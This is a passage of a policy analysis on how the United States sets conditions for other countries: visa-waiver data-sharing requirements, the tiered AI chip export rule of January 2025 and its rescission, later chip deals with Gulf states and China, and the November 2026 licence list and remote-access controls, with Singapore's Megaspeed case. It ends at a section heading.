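Governments can act to meet the other conditions, and there is fair evidence that they have. Israel's entry rules are the clearest case, because DHS could name the old policy, the new one and the people affected. Every member has signed agreements to share information on terrorists and serious criminals. Members also had to upgrade their passports. The bill that the U.S. Congress considered in 2000 to make the programme permanent gave existing members until October 2003 to issue machine-readable passports, and a 2015 law required electronic ones from April 2016. The programme was not the only reason for these upgrades, since EU law was pushing EU countries towards biometric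 passports in the same years.

A country that has signed an information-sharing agreement may still not pass on what it knows about a traveller. In 2022 a British man who had entered under the programme took four people hostage at a synagogue in Texas. A DHS official told the Senate that the British government knew he had been involved in several criminal and potentially terrorism-related incidents, but that none had met the threshold for passing information to the United States.

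### The condition that falls due in December 2026

In February 2022 the Biden administration announced that each member and candidate must also sign an Enhanced Border Security Partnership, which would give DHS access to national biometric records, such as fingerprints, to screen travellers and migrants. The Trump administration has kept the requirement, according to Biometric Update's *EU divisions persist over US border biometric data framework*. A note by the Council of the EU (2025) gives the deadline as 31 December 2026, after which DHS is expected to assess whether each country has complied.

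This goes much further than the agreements members had already signed. According to eucrim's *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes*, the EU's data protection supervisor noted that it would be the first EU agreement to share personal data on a large scale for another country's border and immigration control. In July some EU governments still had "substantial concerns", including about how long the United States could keep the data and with whom it could share it.

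The EU governments negotiated all the same, acknowledging in a note to one another that losing visa-free travel would damage transatlantic relations overall. Talks began in January 2026. On 10 September the European Commission proposed that the EU sign a framework agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026). The agreement still needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council on 28 September, according to Parliament's briefing of that date, *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026). Each country must then conclude its own agreement with Washington, in some cases with its national parliament's consent. The Council had already drafted a reply in which governments could ask the United States for flexibility on the deadline. The EU's negotiating instructions refer to possible consequences for data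 sharing if the United States suspends a member or shortens its citizens' travel authorisations, as it did with Hungary's.

Candidate countries know even less about where they stand. Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania are the only EU countries outside the programme. *Επαναξιολογούν οι ΗΠΑ το πρόγραμμα Visa Waiver, δεν έχουν ενταχθεί νέες χώρες* (Ανδρέου, 2026), a Greek-language report for the Cyprus News Agency, cites sources who said in August that the United States was reassessing the whole programme and had admitted no new countries.

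Members that miss the December deadline could lose their status, since DHS can withdraw it for any reason. Mass removals seem unlikely, because DHS removed no members in 2016, when more than a third of them were not sharing information the law already required. But the administration that withdrew Romania's designation within four months has shown it will use its discretion. A government deciding how much of its citizens' data to hand over has no published rule for predicting what will happen if it misses the deadline.

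## The three-tier US chip rule of January 2025

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule's numbers limited how much computing power a country could buy, but none of them measured what its government did. A country that wants to join the Visa Waiver Program, by contrast, knows which visa refusal rate it has to reach.

The text appeared two days later in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS warned that better AI models would help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction, and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It therefore required a licence to ship advanced data-centre chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers it trusted. Earlier rules had covered only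 some countries. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a research firm's critique of US AI policy, the new rule gave BIS a great deal of leverage over data-centre companies, which had to track and report their chips to get the exceptions.

### The terms for each tier

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others: six around the Pacific (Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, Norway, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales there, but the regulation, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), set a few conditions. Exporters needed no licence if the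 buyer signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the top tier, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The buyer's head office also had to be in the top tier. A Swiss bank's data centre in Frankfurt could not use the exception, because Switzerland was in the middle tier.

The bottom tier was the countries of concern, where BIS kept its existing presumption of denial. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide to the rule by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists China, Iran and North Korea in this tier, along with Cyprus, an EU member that the MTCR recognises as an adherent.

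The middle tier covered all other countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). BIS would presume approval of licence applications for a country until that country had used up a fixed allocation, and then apply a "policy of denial". This was formally stricter than the "presumption of denial" for China, though the difference would hardly have mattered to a buyer.

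### How chips could reach a middle-tier country

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. Dividing a limit by 15,832, the TPP of an H100, gives the approximate number of H100s it allows.

| Route | Limit in the rule (TPP) | In H100s | Counts towards the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
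| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–27 | 49,900 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, if the government has signed an agreement | Up to 1,580 million per country | Up to 99,800 | Yes |
| Approved "national" operator | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Approved "universal" operator | 7% of the company's total AI computing power in any one country | Depends on the company | No |

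The chip numbers in the White House's fact sheet match these limits after rounding.

The country allocation covered three years, and BIS would process applications in the order it received them. Each application needed a purchase order or an equivalent contract, so a company couldn't reserve a share without a real sale. The allocation was small by the standards of the largest AI developers. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus had three times as many H100s as the allocation allowed, plus newer chips.

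CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the allocation would shrink in practice, from 50,000 H100s to about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. This overstates the loss, because the smaller number of chips has the same total TPP. A country buying the newer model would still have lost some useful computing power, since on 8-bit numbers 13,200 GB300s do the work of only about 33,000 H100s. The more important effect was that the allocation stayed fixed while American companies, which had no cap at home, kept building.

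**The small-order exception** was for buyers such as universities and hospitals, and the White House expected it to cover the overwhelming majority of orders. BIS counted all subsidiaries of one parent company as a single buyer but did not limit the number of buyers, so 30 unrelated companies could have imported more in one year than a country's entire three-year allocation. Smugglers could have exploited this by setting up enough companies that looked unconnected. To make that harder, BIS required every buyer to certify that it was within the per-buyer limit, and every seller to give notice before a shipment of about 200 H100s or more.

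**Approved operators** could import far more. A company with its headquarters in the top tier could apply for "universal" status, which let it build data centres in middle-tier countries without further licences. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company from anywhere outside the bottom tier could apply for "national" status, but needed separate approval for each country. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set the national limits about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need.

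Suppose that by 2027 Ardenia, the invented country of earlier sections, had used its full allocation of 49,900 H100s. Suppose also that an approved national operator had installed another 320,000 there, and that an American cloud company had placed 140,000 there, or 7 per cent of its total stock equivalent to two million H100s. Ardenia would have had about 510,000, ten times the number in most headlines. Without approved operators, it would have had only its 49,900 and whatever came in small orders.

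### What a company had to prove

BIS set out 19 numbered conditions for operators. Many of them are exact enough for an inspector to check. An operator had to:

- meet the US government's cybersecurity standard for highly sensitive unclassified data, with an accredited outside assessor confirming this every year
- keep windows out of the server area, and either run guard patrols around the clock or install an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes
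- report twice a year how many controlled chips it had, of what types and in which facilities
- limit how fast data could leave any system that gave access to the weights of an advanced model

An applicant for national status also had to explain how it could show that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a chip moved abroad would respond more slowly.

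All of these criteria are relevant to safety, but some of the other conditions served more than one purpose. Operators had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from countries of concern. Chinese networking equipment might give an outsider a way into a data centre, but buying Chinese AI chips does not make an operator's American ones easier to steal, so the chip restriction mainly took customers away from Chinese chipmakers. The requirement to keep half of all computing power in the United States has even less to do with a foreign site's security. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for it in US export rules and compared it to the Commerce Department's efforts to bring chip manufacturing home.

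Brookings complained that the criteria for universal status were unclear, but the complaint fits national status better. BIS committed to adding no requirements to the published conditions for universal applicants and to deciding their complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate". It gave national applicants no deadline and reserved the right to ask for more depending on the risks it saw in their location. Companies from the middle tier, which most needed to know the requirements in advance, were therefore told less about them.

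### What a country had to prove

BIS gave two reasons for choosing the 18 countries, as Gibson Dunn quotes them. Their governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies", and they had created conditions in which companies would use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. The first criterion is relevant to safety and the second is geopolitical. BIS did not explain how it had weighed them. The regulation lists the countries but gives no criteria for adding or removing one.

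Outsiders therefore had to guess how Washington chose the 18. CSIS sorted them into intelligence partners, close European allies and leaders in semiconductors, then noticed that Greece, Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states were missing. It inferred that Washington had unofficially looked for partners whose re-export controls and enforcement mirrored its own. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) took the 18 to be the allies that had openly aligned with Washington's China policy. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes all three tiers as reflecting the risk of diversion and misuse. These explanations overlap, but they have different policy implications. Poland, for example, should hire more customs investigators if CSIS is right, but toughen its policy towards Beijing if The Diplomat is right.

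Older lists of trusted countries do not explain the choice either. All of the 18 except Taiwan belong to the MTCR, but so do Russia and 16 countries in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Poland and Portugal are also in Country Group A:5, the list of partners that BIS already used for its other export rules. EU members share one regulation on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, yet BIS put ten of them in the top tier, sixteen in the middle and Cyprus at the bottom. This split could have had a sound basis, since national authorities apply the regulation and some surely do it better than others, but BIS published no comparison that would let anyone check.

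A middle-tier government could improve its position only by signing an agreement with Washington, which allowed BIS to up to double the country's allocation. According to the White House, an agreement had to align the country's efforts on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Clean energy does nothing to stop diversion. The regulation did not describe the commitments further, and its list of countries that had signed was empty. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* later pointed out that the rule did not require investment in American AI infrastructure.

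Even a government that signed would have stayed in the middle tier, with a larger allocation. An agreement between the two governments could also affect whether companies were approved as national operators. One paragraph of the rule made it a condition of approval, while another provided only that the United States "may" seek one first. If either government cancelled the agreement, the operators could lose their status. A company in Ardenia with perfect security might therefore have been denied approval, or lost it, because of a diplomatic dispute.

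This contrast between companies and countries was probably deliberate. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised access to "entities and destinations" that accepted safety and security measures. But in the same announcement Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. If the aim was to keep everyone else behind, no improvement in a middle-tier country's controls could have earned it equal terms. Such a cap makes sense for limiting the military power of possible rivals, but it is a poor way to get countries to guard their chips better, since careful and careless countries receive the same amount.

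### Objections from governments and chipmakers

On the day the rule was released, senior European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected in a joint statement to its restrictions on some EU countries and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Rhodium Group thought that treating member states differently would fracture the EU's internal market. A Polish company competing with a German one for the same customers would have faced a national cap that its rival did not. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to bitterly resent their placement after supporting American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

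*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, observed that every middle-tier country had the same allocation, from India to the Solomon Islands. That comes to roughly one H100 for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 16 Solomon Islanders. One advantage of an identical cap is that no government can bargain for a better one, but the cap is unrelated to need or risk.

CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most. Companies there had planned about 3.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the most advanced Nvidia chips. The country's allocation of H100s would draw only about 35 megawatts before cooling. The American software company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken the company over the 7 per cent limit, and one of its executives campaigned publicly against the rule. Malaysia was also the best example of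 what worried BIS, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of the planned capacity by 2027.

Chipmakers feared the rule would hurt their sales. Nvidia spoke out against it, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* summarises critics' argument that the restrictions would leave a gap in the market for foreign competitors to fill until they matched American firms. Brookings predicted that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would invest in supply chains outside American jurisdiction and build closer technology ties with China. It also expected the percentage limits to concentrate supply. A universal operator that used its full 7 per cent in each of three large markets would have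 only 4 of its 25 per cent left for all the other countries in the tier.

The prediction about competitors was weak in the short run. CSIS, itself a critic of the rule, estimated that Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia and expected China to need most of its chips at home. The critics may have had a better case over a decade, because a government that knows it can never reach the top tier has a lasting reason to look for another supplier. CSIS therefore recommended clear requirements for moving up a tier, or at least an intermediate tier with larger allocations for countries that agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

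### The case for the caps

Defenders could point out that the limits would rarely bind. According to CSIS, more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the top tier, and over half was in the United States, so the industry as a whole could meet the percentage limits with little change. Some middle-tier countries would have gained, because buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule let them place small orders without one. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, concluded that the rule closed loopholes for smugglers while arguably making it easier for trusted countries and a few large American cloud companies to get chips.

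However, the total of 510,000 chips for Ardenia assumes that BIS approves a national operator and that an American company chooses to build there. CSIS worried that operators with large loans could not wait for BIS and would lease their buildings to American cloud companies that already had universal status. Brookings likewise expected the favoured firms to use their closeness to regulators to protect their position.

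On 29 April 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, filed its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which urged the government to keep the rule. Anthropic argued that any delay would give China an opportunity to smuggle chips through third countries, and cited the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who had called the embargo on high-end chips DeepSeek's main constraint. Anthropic also wanted data centres to stay in the United States, so that the industry would not move abroad as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it stood to gain from the restrictions. Its smuggling argument supports some control on middle-tier countries, but does not show that an identical cap for each was the right method.

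The security conditions were the strongest part of the case for the rule. Any operator that wanted to grow beyond its country's allocation would have had to meet American standards, and governments that wanted large data centres would have had a reason to help their companies do so. The White House presented the rule as raising security standards for AI, but the 19 conditions applied only to approved operators. Companies that bought chips under ordinary licences or the small-order exception did not have to meet them. Nobody found out how many operators would have tried to meet the conditions, because the main requirements on cybersecurity, staff vetting and physical protection were not due until January 2026.

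### BIS abandons the rule

Several analysts expected President Trump to keep the rule. Gibson Dunn advised companies in January to plan for it, and CSIS thought the new administration would more likely than not expand it, since it suited an "America First" policy and would be useful in negotiations. Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The public comment period was still open, and BIS had received 67 comments.

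In a statement quoted by Kharon, the agency said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Chipmakers and foreign governments had already been making both arguments. BIS did not argue that the caps would have failed to stop diversion, or criticise the lack of a published test for choosing the 18.

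BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The earlier chip controls stayed in force, and BIS issued new guidance the same day on diversion and the use of Chinese chips. But the department had only "initiated" a rescission, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted, so the list of 18 stayed in the regulations for the time being, although nobody was enforcing it.

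## Country deals and the five-country licence list of November 2026

BIS took 18 months to replace the Diffusion Rule. In the meantime, its older controls, which covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, stayed in force. Neither country could buy Nvidia's best chips in large numbers without US approval, which the Trump administration gave partly in return for investment.

### Chips in exchange for investment

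Several policies followed one another between May 2025 and March 2026, and they asked very different things of the governments whose companies wanted chips.

| Policy | What the United States asked of the buyer's government |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the UAE, May 2025 | Investment in American data centres to match its own, and security rules closer to American ones |
| AI exports programme, July 2025 | Nothing directly |
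| Memorandum with Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Protection of American technology from foreign influence, alongside a large investment pledge |
| Rule on sales to China, January 2026 | Nothing; the conditions fell on companies |
| Draft rule, March 2026, withdrawn | Investment in American data centres or security guarantees, for very large orders |

President Trump visited the Gulf in the week that BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments presented plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, which the Emirati company G42 would build. Reuters reported that they were discussing UAE imports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42. The UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to those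 of the United States, with protections against diversion.

Only the promise about security rules bears on safety, and the White House did not say which Emirati laws had to change or who would check them. Bargaining can still produce real changes in security. G42 cut its ties with Chinese suppliers under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and an outsider could confirm this by looking at G42's equipment.

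BIS held back the licences for months. Bloomberg reported that it issued the first in October 2025, once the UAE had firm plans for matching investment. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 60,000 TPP per chip, each company's limit is 2.1 billion TPP, equivalent to about 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation for a middle-tier country, though the rule would have let an approved national operator buy more than 2.1 billion TPP by 2027.

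The Saudi authorisation came in the week of the crown prince's visit to Washington, when Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion and the two governments signed a memorandum on AI. That autumn the United States also reached technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea, but these mostly concerned cooperation on research and standards, and buyers in those countries did not need a licence for the chips.

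A case-by-case deal lets Washington fit the conditions to the buyer, which an identical cap for India and the Solomon Islands could not do. But every other government has to guess what it would need to offer. A country without a sovereign wealth fund cannot offer what the UAE offered, even if it guards its data centres well.

### Selling whole systems, and selling to China

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete American AI systems. The aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Groups of companies propose a package that includes chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. Selected packages get government help, such as loans and diplomatic support. The programme puts the security requirements on the sellers, so the buyer's government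 does not have to pass any test. Sellers still need export licences wherever the ordinary rules require them.

The rule on China also sets conditions for companies. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer presume that they will refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200, and instead weigh each application. The chip must score below 21,000 TPP and stay under a limit on memory speed. The H200 qualifies, with about 15,800 TPP, the same as the H100, but the GB300 does not. The seller must show that American customers will not go short, and it may ship to China at most half as much computing power of that product as it ships to buyers in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

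The US government also takes 25 per cent through a tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States for testing. Some members of Congress objected to the sales, and in January the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would let Congress block them.

None of these conditions depends on what the Chinese government does. China stayed among the countries of concern, but its companies gained a way to apply for a chip that BIS had previously expected to refuse them. Readers therefore can't tell much about a country's access from its tier unless they also know how officials treat each kind of chip.

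In March 2026 Reuters reported on a draft rule that would have turned the Gulf deals into a general system. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering whether to require foreign governments to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft the same month. Stricter terms for larger clusters make sense for safety, since a thief or hostile user could do more harm with more computing power, but the investment condition is unrelated to that risk.

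A smaller clarification did take effect. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that chips bound for a company with a head office or ultimate parent in a country of concern need a licence, even if they are going to its offices elsewhere. The requirement dated from November 2023 and did not cover renting chips.

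### What changed on 19 November 2026

On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, a type of rule that applies first and takes public comments afterwards. The rule took effect three days later. A BIS press release described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice.

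The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence for advanced chips. It also restores the older requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the Diffusion Rule had replaced on paper with a worldwide one, according to Morrison Foerster. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, which the Diffusion Rule had placed in its middle tier, now have no licence requirement based on their location.

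In the five countries, buyers with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence if the exporter reports the sale. If the Commerce Department added Ardenia, the invented country, to the list, an Ardenian university that wanted 64 H100s would need a licence, but an American cloud company operating there could order 50,000 without one. The new list is harder on small local buyers and easier on large American ones than the Diffusion Rule was. Under that rule, the university could have used the exception for small orders, and the cloud company would have had to keep its Ardenian stock within 7 per cent of its total.

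American prosecutors at least have jurisdiction over the parent company and its executives, but a careless American operator gets the exemption as easily as a careful one.

The new rule also disadvantages chip designers in the listed countries. When a factory makes an advanced chip for an outside designer, BIS presumes it is a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The new rule gives the factory fewer ways to show this if the designer comes from a country that faces a licence requirement. A Singaporean start-up that designs its own processor may therefore find it harder to get the chip made in Taiwan.

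### Renting chips at a distance

The other main change, the control on remote access, applies to any data centre in the world that rents more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from countries of concern.

This control closed a gap created by BIS's own guidance. The agency advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was outside its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The unenforced Diffusion Rule had also aimed to limit China's use of offshore data centres, as the law firm Miller Chevalier notes.

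The licence requirement can also arise years after delivery. For example, an Ardenian operator that lawfully imported 5,000 H100s could rent 500 of them (7.9 million TPP) to a Chinese AI company without a licence. If the customer rented 300 more, the total would reach 12.7 million TPP and the operator would have to apply for a licence, although no chip had moved. BIS will judge such applications case by case.

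Separate sites count together if they are "linked", meaning that a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count theirs together, and expects the threshold and counting method to be a main subject of comments. An operator could rent one Chinese customer 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites, 7,000 in all, and stay below the threshold at each. The customer would struggle to train one very large model across them, but it could run finished models for its users or train many smaller ones.

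By market standards, 760 H100s is a small number. They would draw about half a megawatt before cooling, less than a thousandth of the capacity that ByteDance had planned to lease in Malaysia. The rule therefore covers nearly any serious rental to a Chinese AI developer. It leaves out "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products or videos for each user, because BIS does not see the same threat in them. That could be a large exemption for a company like ByteDance. It is also hard for data centre operators to apply, because the same chips can select videos or train a language model, and the operator has to know which they are doing.

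Operators already renting above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about whether such past arrangements were legal "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have an interest in contesting those statements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned governments that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It will consider penalties that include import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the US export control system, and bans on foreign companies that take part. Import restrictions could hurt exporters with no connection to AI chips, such as those selling palm oil or furniture. BIS did not set out a sequence of steps leading to these penalties, as the FATF does, so a government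 cannot easily tell when failing to catch smugglers counts as tolerating evasion.

The rule also removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the worldwide licence requirement and several licence exceptions. BIS kept an exception for companies that develop and make the chips, and its claim to jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips anywhere in the world. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

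### Why these five

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives only one reason for choosing the five countries, the risk of diversion. It calls this risk "higher-than-normal" in the summary, a comparison with other countries, and "unacceptable" in the list of changes, a judgement about what Washington will tolerate. It supports neither description with figures for smuggled chips, failed inspections or prosecutions. The press release gives no reason for choosing the five.

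So if officials used a test, they both set it and did the measuring themselves. They had some evidence. In a joint statement on the same day as the rule, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. But they did not break these cases down by country, and the Trump administration chose which cases to count. A country with many prosecutions may have more smugglers, or it may only have drawn more attention from American investigators.

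Once a country is listed, every exporter needs a licence for every buyer there without an American parent, whatever the buyer's record. How BIS uses its discretion beyond this fixed rule will matter more, because a requirement that officials waive within a fortnight has little effect, while a year's wait can lead a buyer to cancel a data centre.

The summary lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but it describes no steps by which a country could leave. When Kuwait went onto the FATF's grey list, it knew the three things it had to fix. The five countries are closer to the position of Romania, which lost its visa-free status without learning which condition it had failed.

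Malaysia shows how little a government can infer from the list. In July 2025 it began requiring permits, with 30 days' notice, for exports and transshipments of American high-performance AI chips. A safety-based test would reward such a law, though only inspections could show whether Malaysian customs officers enforce it. Earlier that month, Bloomberg had reported that BIS was drafting licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand over suspected smuggling to China. Sixteen months later both countries were on the list. The permits may have worked badly, or officials in Washington may have given them little weight.

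That draft suggests the list was not a hurried answer to a scandal, since officials had suspected two of the five countries for more than a year. The size of the trade also makes Singapore and Malaysia natural routes for diversion. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. It is far from the Southeast Asian smuggling routes that worried BIS, and in 2025 Trump imposed heavy tariffs on it over the prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. BIS may have evidence of diversion through Brazil, but none has been published, so Brazilians can reasonably suspect that the dispute played some part.

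### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

On the day the rule came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called it an important step and said that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His statement dealt with China's access and did not discuss the five countries. It also appears to conflict with the January rule, under which BIS may license H200s for Chinese buyers.

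In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the rental of computing power directly. By March the law firm Latham & Watkins was advising companies on how to prepare, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The November rule does part of what the bill would do, without a new law.

Within two days of the announcement, China threatened to retaliate. The immediate effect on companies was more paperwork, because data centres, chip factories and exporters now have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies raise objections with BIS, alone or through trade associations, before the comment period closes.

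### Megaspeed and Singapore

Singapore's case shows that a government can cooperate with inspectors and still end up on the list. It began with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in deals and says some of the chips may have gone on to China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began a separate inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud that month, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. In May, the American investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company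 on its "no sell" list.

Also in June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed together for an end-use check, which examines whether a buyer is keeping exported goods where it declared and using them as promised. They inspected goods and documents and interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive. The US Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed all this in their joint statement but did not disclose what the check found.

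The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the suspected false declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and the government barred her from returning to Singapore. Investigations into the company and six other people continue.

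American investigators want to know whether chips went to a forbidden buyer, while Singapore's police had to decide whether somebody had broken Singaporean law, for example by lying on a form. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it will act against companies that use the country to get around them. The police decision therefore does not settle where the chips are. Malaysia's permit law covers the export itself, so its prosecutors could act on a shipment even if every declaration were true.

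Most of the public first heard of Megaspeed in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, whom some American authorities suspect of ties to Chinese espionage. Beijing rejects the allegation, and Reuters could not verify it. That day, CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance. A count of serial numbers is the right kind of evidence, but Megaspeed is paying for this one, so it would be more convincing if officials repeated it. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

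BIS listed Singapore four days after the resignation. The timing suggests that the scandal at least sped up the rule. Morrison Foerster also notes worldwide attention to diversion and the prospect of close scrutiny from Congress. Singapore's government replied the same day. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes a spokesperson who called the country "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws.

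*S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Wong went further on 17 November, after a regional summit in Manila. He offered to help the United States check companies in Singapore that use advanced chips, and cited the June 2025 visit as proof that this already worked. He was more worried about the companies and data centres that use chips in Singapore than about chips that companies buy through Singapore and ship elsewhere. Those chips make up the great majority of Singapore's recorded sales, but he thought the country could manage the loss of some of that trade.

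Also on 17 November, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American under secretary who runs BIS. They acknowledged a strong record of cooperation between their agencies and agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology for users in Singapore. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) also reported this outcome. The wording does not specify whether the arrangements would involve faster licences, a list of approved companies or removal from the five-country licence list.

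The June 2025 check raises a problem for any government in Singapore's position. Letting inspectors in is one of the most useful things a country can do about diversion, but it also makes diversion easier to find. If officials count discovered cases against a country and give no credit for the cooperation that led to them, its government does better by keeping inspectors out. BIS may well have given Singapore credit in private, but it has published nothing that would show other governments that cooperation helps. Singapore was also among the first countries to sign Pax Silica, an American-led declaration of December 2025 on securing the AI supply chain, but it was still put on the list.

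On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that the company now needs American permission to obtain US exports, which BIS will probably refuse. Wong said during a visit to Canberra that Singapore was still examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law. The blacklisting applies only to the company under suspicion, whereas the licence requirement of four days earlier covers every buyer in Singapore without an American parent, including those not suspected of anything.

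## What a safety-based test of a country could measure

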